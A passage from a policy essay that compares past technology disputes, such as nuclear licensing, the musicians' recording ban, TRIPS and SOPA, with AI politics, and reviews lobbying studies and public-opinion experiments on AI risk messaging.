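4. California therefore needed a reason other than safety, and it had one. A committee of its legislature had called the waste problem "largely economic". Without a disposal method, spent fuel could fill the storage pools and force reactors to shut down, which made new plants a poor investment. The law asked only whether an approved method existed and left its safety to federal regulators.
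5. Courts should not search for a hidden motive, because legislators vote for the same bill for different reasons. The search would also be pointless, since a state could stop plants one at a time by finding that each was uneconomic.
6. The state law did not conflict with federal law. A federal licence allows a utility to build a plant but does not oblige it to, so a utility could obey both governments. Congress wanted to promote nuclear power, but not "at all costs".

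All nine justices agreed on the result, but Harry Blackmun, joined by John Paul Stevens, rejected the third step. He argued that Congress had reserved only the question of how to build and run a plant safely, and that a state could refuse to have one even out of "fear of a core meltdown". He objected to a test that made the same halt lawful or unlawful depending on the reason given for it.

That test gives legislators a reason to keep quiet about safety. In 2019 the Court upheld Virginia's ban on uranium mining, and Justice Neil Gorsuch warned that judges who looked for hidden motives would encourage "secrecy and subterfuge" in state legislatures, according to Our Daily Planet's *Supreme Court Upholds Virginia's Uranium Mining Ban* (2019). His opinion, which only two other justices joined, limited the California precedent to building nuclear plants, which he said had always been a federal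 matter. A federal override of state AI laws could create the same incentive if it reserved model safety to the federal government but let states regulate data centers for their effect on electricity prices.

California kept its moratorium. Forty years after the case, the United States still had no permanent repository for spent fuel from commercial reactors.

### Safer reactors or fewer

Researchers still disagree about whether such fights made nuclear power safer. Cohen studied licensing cases from 1966 to 1978. The average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months for utilities that applied in 1966 to almost 38 months for those that applied in 1970. She concluded that most of the delay came from the regulator's staff examining real safety and environmental questions. Opponents who tried to stall with procedural tricks mostly failed. She warned that a plan to speed up licensing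 could therefore threaten safety.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that each extra month of delay added about a third of one percent to a plant's construction cost, and other estimates were twice as high. At those rates, the 25 months added between 1966 and 1970 would have raised costs by roughly 8 to 16 percent. According to a RAND study, however, permit time probably had little effect on costs. The waits had also begun to lengthen before Calvert Cliffs, and applicants in 1968 already waited 23 months.

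Later statistical studies link state politics to delays and higher costs at nuclear plants. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that plants waited about 9 percent longer for an operating licence when state involvement in licensing was one standard deviation higher. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) finds that nuclear plants cost more to build in states with more pro-environmental politics, but coal plants did not. Several leading environmentalists of the time preferred coal, at least as a temporary fuel. Both studies report correlations, and states may have intervened most where plants already had problems.

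When fewer new reactors are built, old ones may also stay in use longer. According to Qian's *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (2023), growth in the number of nuclear plants slowed worldwide after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, mostly because construction took longer in democracies. As a result, countries kept older and less safe plants running. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves, which Qian takes as a sign that rival energy companies influenced policy. Qian studied the reaction to an accident rather than the effect of lawsuits, but any campaign that stops new plants and leaves old ones alone could have the same result.

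The evidence that opposition reduced the number of reactors is stronger than the evidence that it made them safer. Cohen shows that regulators spent the extra review time on real problems, but does not show how many accidents this prevented. Longer reviews did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which the NRC imposed new requirements on operator training and control rooms.

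### The musicians' recording ban

In August 1942, members of the American Federation of Musicians stopped making records. Sound films had already put thousands of theatre musicians out of work, as the historian James Kraft recounts in *Stage to Studio* (1996). The union now feared that radio stations and jukeboxes would replace live bands with recordings that its own members had made.

Copyright law did not entitle performers to payment when a station played their records, so the union relied on labour law. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law, but the courts dismissed the case because a federal statute protected strikes from injunctions. The union's president, James Petrillo, also refused President Roosevelt's wartime appeal to end the ban.

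Decca settled in 1943, and the two largest companies, RCA Victor and Columbia, followed in November 1944. All three agreed to pay a small royalty on each record into a union fund, which hired musicians for free public concerts. In 1947 Congress restricted employers' payments to union-run funds. After a second ban in 1948, an independent trustee took charge of the money.

The settlement spread some of the gains from recording to musicians who had lost work because of it. But it didn't limit how stations used records, and live music on the radio continued to decline. The fund grew when record sales grew, so the union had a financial interest in the technology it had fought. Payments from AI developers could give authors a similar interest in AI.

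Singers did not belong to the union, so record companies kept recording them during the ban, with vocal groups in place of bands. Many historians of popular music believe the ban inadvertently helped solo singers displace the big bands, whose players the union represented.

### Patents, trade and access to knowledge

The companies behind the 1994 Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) wanted to stop foreign firms from copying their medicines, software and films. The United Nations agency for intellectual property had little power to enforce its treaties, and poorer countries had a majority there. Susan Sell, a political scientist, describes in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003) how executives from twelve American corporations, including Pfizer and IBM, persuaded their government to move intellectual property into trade talks.

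The campaign for TRIPS, the trade agreement on intellectual property, combined venue shopping with issue linkage. The United States could threaten tariffs against countries with weak patent laws and offer them better access to its markets for clothing and farm goods. The companies behind the campaign also recruited business groups in Europe and Japan, which pressed their own governments. Because the Uruguay Round was a single package, a country that rejected TRIPS would have had to give up the rest of the deal.

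The companies got most of what they wanted. Members of the new World Trade Organization had to offer patents lasting at least twenty years from filing, including on medicines, and could face trade sanctions if they did not. Poorer countries received extra time to comply.

Their success also created opposition. By 2001 an Indian manufacturer was offering AIDS drugs for about $350 a year per patient, while patented versions cost more than $10,000. Health campaigners blamed patents for needless deaths. That April, 39 drug companies dropped a lawsuit against a South African law meant to make medicines cheaper. In November trade ministers declared that governments could license other manufacturers to make a patented drug without the owner's consent.

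AIDS activists later formed a coalition with free-software programmers, farmers, students and genomic scientists under the name "access to knowledge". In *The Access to Knowledge Mobilization and the New Politics of Intellectual Property* (2008), law professor Amy Kapczynski asked how this was possible. Theories of interest-group politics had suggested such a coalition was unlikely, because strong patents and copyrights bring large gains to a few companies and scattered losses to everyone else.

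Kapczynski argued that groups have to work out what their interests are before they can act on them, and that law influences how they understand those interests. Intellectual property law restricted both farmers who wanted to save seed and programmers who wanted to share code, which gave them a common opponent and vocabulary. This is close to what sociologists call frame bridging. But a group does not fully control the ideas it uses, and Kapczynski warned that a successful frame can also help the group's opponents organise.

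Anupam Chander and Madhavi Sunder pointed out in *The Romance of the Public Domain* (2004) that knowledge free for all to use mostly benefits those with the money and skill to exploit it. Indigenous groups that wanted to control their traditional medicines therefore had reason to distrust the coalition's campaign for openness.

### The defeat of SOPA and PIPA

In 2011 the film and music industries backed two bills against foreign websites that offered pirated work, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the PROTECT IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. Both would have let courts order payment and advertising companies to stop dealing with such sites, and early versions would have made internet providers block them. The US Chamber of Commerce and the main federation of American unions, usually opponents, supported the bills.

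The coalition against the Stop Online Piracy Act and the PROTECT IP Act was even more mixed than the one supporting them. Internet companies feared new costs, civil liberties groups feared censorship, and engineers feared damage to the internet's address system. Some conservatives and progressives in Congress joined them. On January 18, 2012, Wikipedia closed its English site for a day, and thousands of other sites joined the protest. Two days later, congressional leaders shelved both bills.

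Yochai Benkler and colleagues studied the campaign in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* (2013). They began with online news and blog posts that mentioned the bills or an earlier version of them, then followed the links in those posts to find more. This gave them nearly 10,000 items published between September 2010 and January 2012. They mapped which sites linked to which over time, treating sites with more incoming links as more prominent in the debate. They also classified the main sites by hand and interviewed participants.

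For much of the debate, small technology news sites such as Techdirt and advocacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation were prominent, often more prominent than large newspapers. Established media later amplified their work. Different sites led at different times, and campaigners kept trying new tactics, such as online petitions and tools for phoning Congress. Benkler and colleagues saw this as evidence that a decentralised public can use expert knowledge to influence national policy.

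The map measures what writers paid attention to, which may differ from what moved legislators. It records links to blog posts but not private meetings with lobbyists, and it covers only one campaign, which succeeded. It does weaken the claim that Google simply directed the protest, since many of the most prominent sites had been working on the issue long before the blackout.

Copyright owners got no new power over foreign sites, and the opponents kept the internet as it was. Blocking a bill also required less agreement than writing one, because an engineer and a libertarian could both call for a "no" vote without agreeing on what Congress should do about piracy.

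### Copyright in place of privacy

Cindy Lee Garcia had a stronger grievance than any of these industries but a much weaker legal claim. She was paid about $500 for a small part in what she thought was an adventure film. The producer dubbed over her voice and used five seconds of her performance in *Innocence of Muslims*, an anti-Islamic video that set off violent protests in 2012. She received death threats and asked Google to take the video off YouTube.

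Garcia wanted to protect her safety and reputation, but a federal statute shields websites from most claims over what their users post. The statute makes an exception for intellectual property, so she claimed a copyright in her own performance. In February 2014, a federal appeals panel ordered Google to remove the video.

In *Garcia v. Google* (2015), a larger panel of the same court reversed the order. It held that an actor does not own a separate copyright in a few seconds of someone else's film, because otherwise every extra in a crowd scene could block the film's release. It also found that copyright protects an author's interest in a work and did not cover the harms Garcia feared. She had kept the video off YouTube for over a year but ended up with no lasting remedy.

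Others have used copyright this way with more success. Jessica Silbey and Eric Goldman collected cases in *Copyright's Memory Hole* (2019), including those of doctors who made patients sign over the copyright in any future reviews and a businessman who bought the rights to an unflattering photograph so that he could demand its removal. Copyright suits this purpose because websites usually take material down quickly when an owner complains, and a true statement or a newsworthy picture can still infringe.

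The article argues that such claims harm the public, since copyright exists to encourage the spread of knowledge and these owners want to suppress it. Copyright also helps victims of intimate images posted without consent, many of whom had few other remedies when the practice first spread. Silbey and Goldman would rather have privacy law deal with privacy harms, because courts can then weigh those harms against the public's right to know. But this does little for victims whose legislatures have not yet passed an adequate law.

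### What the comparison can support

In these cases, the remedy depended on the law that people used. Musicians who withheld their labour won money, and environmental groups that sued over procedure won procedural requirements. Remedies that closely matched the original concern addressed it best, as cooling towers did for warm water. A few cases are enough to show that such outcomes are possible and how they came about.

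Earlier technology fights are not a random sample, so they can't show how often proxy fights help or harm. Historians remember the disputes that reached a high court or filled the newspapers, and campaigners choose examples that suit their argument. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compares AI with nuclear power, while Andrew Freedman, in *Campaigns in Emerging Issues*, draws lessons for AI coalitions from the regulation of cannabis.

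A state can refuse to host a nuclear reactor, but a company can train an AI model in one place and offer it everywhere. When the environmentalists sued, every reactor already needed a permit from the AEC, so the court could add a condition to it, but the United States has no such permit for frontier models.

Lawsuits also had more time to affect nuclear plants than they have to affect AI models. A nuclear plant took ten to twelve years to plan and build, so a lawsuit could change its design before it opened. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a court may still be considering one model when its successor is already in use. Courts and legislators can act faster against data centers, which need land, power and local approval.

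## Statistical studies of lobbying and parliamentary speech

Political scientists have studied larger samples to find out whether mixed coalitions get what they want. These samples include thousands of bills and regulations and, for AI, more than a million parliamentary speeches. Most of the lobbying studies cover years before legislators paid much attention to AI. The AI studies cover what people said or wrote, which may differ from what became law.

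### Coalitions and agency rules

A US agency that plans a regulation usually has to publish a draft and consider the comments it receives. David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee studied this process in *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (2012). They found that coalitions were influential when their members agreed on a position and some could supply technical information. But groups agree most readily on changes that few people oppose, so agreement may partly indicate that a change was easy to win.

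The White House budget office reviews many rules before agencies issue them, and groups lobby there too. In *Influence and the Administrative Process*, Haeder and Yackee (2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations that went through this review. They argued that lobbying would work best when different groups agreed. They found that rules were more likely to change when groups had lobbied on them.

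*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examines comments that several organisations signed together, on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, but did not favour those of bipartisan coalitions or coalitions dominated by business. A joint letter on AI from a conservative and a progressive advocacy group might therefore influence an agency less than one from a union, a hospital and a university.

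A related study, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021), complicates this result. It examined groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor, and found that influence on behalf of their most disadvantaged members was associated with organisational diversity and financial resources, but not with working in a coalition by itself. Signed comments also leave out private meetings, and an agency may adopt a recommendation that it already liked.

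### Getting a bill considered

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on American social policy, explains why diversity might help coalitions in Congress. Different kinds of groups have different skills and contacts, and legislators find a message more credible when it comes from several kinds of group. A diverse coalition is also hard to hold together, so its existence suggests that its members care about the issue. Phinney's evidence comes largely from welfare reform, a single, unusually prominent policy area.

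Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, tested the idea on 4,757 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014. The study was a dissertation chapter that later became a journal article. The nonprofit MapLight had recorded which organisations publicly supported or opposed each bill and assigned each organisation to one of 430 industries and causes. Lorenz counted the industries and causes in favour of a bill and subtracted those against it. Three drug companies would count as one interest, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a patients' group would count as three. The outcome was whether a committee marked up the bill (met to consider amendments) or sent it to the full chamber.

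Bills with more diverse support were more likely to be considered. An increase of two standard deviations, or about 18 more industries and causes among the supporters, was associated with a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of consideration. Campaign contributions made no reliable difference. Having more supporting organisations seemed to hurt a bill's chances, as a similar increase in their number was associated with a 10.8 point lower chance of consideration.

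The model's estimates also imply that, when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, adding an organisation from a new industry raises the odds of consideration by about 2 percent, while adding one from an industry that already backs the bill lowers them by about 1 percent. A coalition for an AI bill would therefore gain a little from its first nurses' union but nothing from a tenth software company.

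In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz explained that committee chairs have little time and prefer bills that can pass, and that diverse support is a sign that a bill will appeal to many legislators. The link between diverse support and committee consideration was stronger when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, which makes any bill harder to pass. It was also stronger for bills sponsored by majority-party members.

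The sample is a weakness, since MapLight chose newsworthy bills, some of which it picked because they were already advancing. Committees reported about 21 percent of the bills in its data, compared with 7 percent of all bills. Groups from new industries might also join after a committee has acted, in which case the committee's decision would explain the diversity. Lorenz adjusted for the total number of groups lobbying and saw no evidence that latecomers consistently favour bills that advance, but had to assume that the mix of supporters stays roughly constant.

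### Attention and content

Lorenz's measure counts any markup as a success, whatever happens there. Members rewrite bills at markups, so the measure doesn't capture influence over what a bill says. If a committee took up a frontier safety bill with broad support, deleted the outside audits and approved the rest, the bill would look the same in the data as one that kept its audits.

Agencies can also acknowledge an argument without acting on it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Love found that the binding text did not change in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, and argued that agencies cite comments partly to protect their rules in court.

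*When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined whether 122 coalitions attained their policy preferences on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. It defined diversity as the range of economic and social interests in a coalition, such as business associations alongside charities. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but less success on those that attracted few.

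Junk's explanation is that policymakers fear a backlash when many groups are watching, and that outside pressure makes awkward partners cooperate. If the pattern holds for AI, a broad coalition would be most useful in a public fight such as the one over preemption. It could be a handicap when officials are quietly deciding what an auditor must check, although that decision may matter more for safety. A coalition can also succeed because the government already wanted the same outcome, and Junk's comparison cannot fully rule this out.

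### Joining the likely winner

All these studies share a selection problem, because groups may join forces on measures already likely to succeed. Suppose 100 bills each have a 60 percent chance of passing and another 100 each have a 10 percent chance. Mixed coalitions form behind 50 bills in the first group and 10 in the second, but have no effect on whether they pass. On average, 31 of the 60 bills with mixed support pass, or 52 percent, compared with 39 of the other 140, or 28 percent. A researcher who compared the two rates would wrongly credit the coalitions with a gain of 24 percentage points.

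Groups do seem to consider their chances of success when they lobby. Heaney and Leifeld (2018) argued in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may give more to a bipartisan coalition if they see bipartisanship as a sign of likely success. In *Policy Influence*, Devin Judge-Lord raises the similar difficulty that the decision to run a public pressure campaign may depend on how well the organisers expect their lobbying to go.

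A simple comparison can also understate what unusual partners contribute, if groups look for them because they are in a hard fight. Phinney found that mixed coalitions tend to form when an issue is prominent, its effects are uncertain and the two sides are closely matched. A systematic review, *Lobbying Coalitions and Their Determinants*, likewise lists the prominence of an issue among the main influences on whether groups join. Researchers can adjust for prominence by counting lobbyists, but Lorenz found no good measure of uncertainty about a bill's effects.

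### AI and work in 33 parliaments

For AI, the largest body of evidence is parliamentary speech. For *Meeting the Coming Wave*, Chueri and Törnberg (2026) collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026, and looked for those about AI and work. A multilingual keyword search found 19,411 candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google language model, then classified each candidate by whether the speaker presented AI as a threat to workers, an opportunity or both, and by what response the speaker proposed. The model was given each speech in its original language, without the speaker's party.

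The model agreed with a human coder on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8 percent of 538 cases. On 190 speeches chosen to be difficult, it agreed with a second coder 85.8 percent of the time.

Only 5,317 speeches qualified, or about one in 285, but the subject is coming up more often. Candidate speeches rose from 1.06 percent of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026, and the share of candidates that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Of the responses that speakers proposed, 55.2 percent were investment and help with adopting AI, 21.8 percent were regulation or restriction, 20.6 percent were training and 2.3 percent were compensation for workers.

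Only the radical left put restriction first. About nine in ten of its speeches with a clear view of AI's effect on work described a threat. Greens were evenly split between restriction and investment. Social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally but leaned towards investment. The radical right, much like conservatives and liberals, mostly described an opportunity, even though earlier research had found that workers exposed to automation are more likely to support radical-right parties. These speeches show little sign of a left-right alliance to restrict AI at work. Such an alliance might still form over children's safety, which the study did not cover.

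After adjusting for party family, country and year, Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to describe AI as an opportunity and to favour investment. Opposition parties were more likely to describe it as a threat and to favour restriction. The comparison does not establish that taking office changes a party's position, but campaigners who win over an opposition party may lose its support if it enters government.

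Copyright was prominent even in debates about jobs. When the researchers used software to group the pro-regulation speeches by topic, the largest group, at 36.1 percent, concerned copyright, the creative industries and the media. Safeguards against job losses followed at 27.2 percent, and algorithmic management, platform work and human oversight together made up 13.0 percent. These groupings are exploratory, and a speech about protecting illustrators concerns a very different kind of regulation from a law on testing frontier models.

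### Evidence given to officials

Tran and colleagues counted the sources cited in 2,664 comments on AI that were sent to American regulators in response to 40 proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did, while trade associations cited legal sources heavily. A coalition of unlike groups could combine these kinds of evidence, which may be one way diversity helps.

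Citations can still be self-serving, and just 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55 percent of all the citations to a commenter's own work. The study also cannot show whether any of the cited evidence changed a rule, since many of the 40 proceedings have not yet led to one.

The researchers excluded short submissions and mass campaigns to concentrate on substantive comments. As an example of a mass campaign, they cite two nearly identical letters from people in the animation industry, who objected to AI companies' demands for exceptions to copyright law. The data set is therefore a poor guide to how many people a proxy fight mobilises.

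State governments have written about AI at greater length. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, analysed reports from AI committees in 18 US states, most of them published by the end of 2024. The reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. The researchers also compared the risks mentioned with those in a database of 65 research documents:

| Risk | Research documents | State reports |
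|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Worse performance for some groups | 17% | 50% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the states, because the database consists of documents written to classify AI's risks. Still, none of the 18 committees discussed the danger that worries many AI safety groups most. State officials would be readier to talk with those groups about jobs and unequal treatment, which gives the groups a practical reason to seek partners who work on those subjects. But a bill drafted around the officials' existing concerns could leave out frontier safety.

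### Simulated coalitions

Some researchers now use language models to simulate how companies and governments respond to a policy. In *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), simulated actors offered one another deals on 15 laws and other policy measures. They made 74 proposals, and in 14 cases the partner had independently proposed a deal too. These matches produced seven coalitions, including one between Anthropic and OpenAI on California's SB 1047. In reality, OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic eventually gave it qualified support.

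The simulated actors were also sensitive to instructions. In a separate exercise on export controls for AI chips, none of 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers told the actors to seek partners from the other country, 37 of 72 coalitions included both. Simulations like this can suggest deals worth investigating, but they are not evidence that real groups would make them.

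### How to measure safety provisions

No data set yet measures whether AI bills with mixed support contain stronger safety provisions. Le and colleagues counted 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, of which 14 became law. That is too few laws to compare, so a study would also need to include failed bills and bills from state legislatures.

For each bill, researchers would record which groups supported it and when, counting only those that declared their support before the first markup. They would need to refine MapLight's categories to count AI developers, AI safety groups and artists' unions separately. Coders who did not know which groups supported the bill would then score every version of its text for safety-relevant policy, counting only binding duties. They would score preemption separately, since a bill can add a federal duty while removing stronger state ones.

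Scoring every version of a bill matters because the final text alone can mislead. For example, bills with mixed support might average 6 points out of 10 when introduced and 5 in their last version, while other bills stay at 3. Comparing only the final texts would make mixed coalitions look good for safety, since their bills score 5 and the others 3. But the bills with mixed support lost a point after they were introduced, perhaps because a partner traded an audit clause for something it wanted more.

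To deal with selection, the researchers could ask forecasters to estimate each bill's chances on the day it was introduced, before most groups had taken sides, and then compare bills with similar forecasts. They could also look for events that brought a group into AI politics for unrelated reasons, such as a strike over pay, and see what happened to bills already under discussion. Neither method is perfect. A strike, for example, may change legislators' minds directly. Few bills have any frontier safety provision, so for some years such a study could detect only large effects.

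## Experiments on persuading the public

Survey researchers can avoid the selection problem that affects lobbying studies by randomly assigning people to read different arguments. They have studied whether talk of one AI danger makes people worry less about others, and which arguments win support for AI rules. Campaigners and companies investigate the second question with message tests, which are surveys or focus groups that compare how different arguments change opinion.

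These studies measure up to three outcomes: concern about a risk, willingness to act on it (by signing a petition, for example), and support for a specific safety rule, such as compulsory testing of frontier models. These outcomes don't always go together. People may worry about AI for years without writing to a legislator, or favour compulsory testing without being especially worried.

### The distraction argument

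In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Critics answered that talk of existential risk (the risk of human extinction or comparable damage) diverts attention from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography, and that this diversion suits technology companies.

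The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms has several steps, and any of them could fail. In one version, such talk increases hype and investment, which then cause the distraction. The philosophical analysis *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment gave people more reason to fear extinction. The analysis considers it more plausible that executives could distract from present harms by resisting regulation and recommending self-regulation instead.

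Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings about existential risk from AI distract the public from its immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which ran between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

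Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about catastrophic risks from AI, a second about immediate harms and a third about benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone.

Participants then rated catastrophic risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that these ratings mixed up how probable an outcome was with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In Study 3, they used all three ratings. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

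| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
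| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of a change at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment accounts for the study's 69 hypotheses, since testing that many will produce some striking results by luck. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

The headlines made catastrophe seem more credible, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 that concern rose. The only sign of distraction came in Study 2, where readers rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed significance. Study 3, which was larger, did not reproduce this result, but it had no British participants, so these experiments can't rule out a small effect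 in Britain.

Participants thought immediate harms much more likely than catastrophes but rated the two about equal in impact. A catastrophe should be worse by definition, so the ratings suggest that people do not use such scales to compare outcomes. Participants can also rate every risk as serious, because rating one highly does not require rating another lower. Reading five headlines once may also affect people differently from years of news coverage.

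### Attention in government

Legislators have limited time and staff, so extinction warnings could still crowd out other subjects in a parliament even if they don't in voters' minds. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* makes this accusation against Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised American companies' voluntary rules. AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on the harms of automated systems, says she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act some months later. This sequence fits the accusation, but industry lobbying or worries about European competitiveness could explain her actions equally well.

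American events from the same year suggest the opposite. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud and privacy as well as dangerous capabilities. In August, the Ford Foundation gave more than $1 million each to the Algorithmic Justice League and the Distributed AI Research Institute, two groups that work on present harms, although foundations may plan such grants long in advance. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who once made the distraction argument, has since withdrawn it. He observes that people working on AI safety and on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have been reluctant to cooperate.

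Researchers have not settled the question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's results are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals. It leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In these areas, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues argue that influential policy agendas can hide well-documented harms.

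For frontier safety, the opposite effect may matter more. Campaigners who emphasise jobs or children might reduce concern about catastrophe, or take up time that legislators would have spent on it. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could test the first possibility, since one group read only about immediate harms, but they report regressions only for the effects of the catastrophe headlines. The state AI committees described earlier discussed jobs but not loss of control over AI, which is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

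### Which themes prompt action

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) wanted to know which messages would make Americans most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. They surveyed 1,063 people over two days in October 2025, using three short messages on each of six themes (children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. This method, maximum difference scaling, makes people choose between messages, whereas a rating scale lets them give every message the same score.

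Of the six themes, jobs scored highest and children second. The three messages about children had the most similar scores, so the theme seems to work however campaigners word it. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall, although it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Each theme had only three messages, a small sample of what could be written about it. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which a speaker recalled that AI had been a good therapist until it made them "doubt what's even real anymore". Without that message, the theme's average rose to zero, meaning that people chose the other two as best about as often as they chose them as worst. A better message about extinction might have raised that theme's score too.

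A message that comes last in a contest can still have an effect by itself. In a pilot by Wilson, an advocate of a mass movement for AI safety, people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards 79 percent said they were more concerned, and 80 percent said they had become more supportive of federal AI regulation. People who have just read a warning may overstate how much it changed their minds, but Hoes and Gilardi's randomised comparison also found some increase in concern.

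Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons why extinction messages are weak. People avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The survey did not test these explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss an apparent counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which depicted nuclear war and influenced public opinion. They argue that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war was less abstract to them than an AI takeover is to people today.

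Even the winning theme may not produce much action. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The survey measured which message people found compelling, but not whether they acted on it or supported any particular rule.

The authors worked for the communications agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which researches how to mobilise the public on AI. Their employers presumably paid for the survey. The authors argue openly for mobilisation, and their conclusion that campaigners should lead with everyday harms suits organisations that want a large movement.

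### The British test

A larger test in Britain, published in March 2026 by Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, did record an action, which was signing a real petition for AI regulation. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site where many people discuss AI safety, reports some of the results. According to the post, the Lab randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed the petition.

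The index scores seem to be relative to the other harms, so a score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of people would act. Signing the petition is stronger evidence of willingness to act than a survey answer, but it takes only seconds, and the petition calls for regulation in general rather than a specific safety rule.

AI-enabled warfare caused the most concern in this test, as The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reported, but environmental harm scored highest for willingness to act. The network, which tracks opposition to AI, had inferred from the level of concern that warfare was the most likely cause of protest. The forum post suggests that people act on harms that are specific, local and possible to fight, such as a data center in their own county.

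The British ranking is also a reason for caution about the American one, in which jobs came first from a list that did not include the environment. Environmental messages may work in the United States too, since many Americans have signed petitions against data centers. In an online experiment on AI's energy use by the economist Abel Brodeur, negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for government subsidies. Whether a scientist or a journalist delivered the messages made little difference.

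Sam Nadel, the Lab's director, had proposed the research in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, an appeal for about $53,000 on the funding site Manifund. The stated aim was to produce evidence that AI safety campaigners and their funders could "use immediately". The appeal had raised nothing by early December 2025, with 15 days left, so the money for the research probably came from elsewhere. Over the previous year the Lab had received around $240,000 for its work on AI, climate and animal rights movements. Its funders included the craigslist Charitable Fund, the Climate Emergency Fund and the Joseph Rowntree Foundation.

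### From worry to a specific rule

Support for regulation in general is already high. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reported that two-thirds of people in a King's College London survey wanted close regulation of AI companies even if it slowed development. *UK Compass*, a report on a survey of 2,774 British adults, also found an overwhelming preference for more active regulation. These answers do not show which rules people want. In the King's survey, more than half also supported guaranteed retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a tax on the companies that replace them. A campaign about jobs could easily produce demand for those measures but not for testing frontier models.

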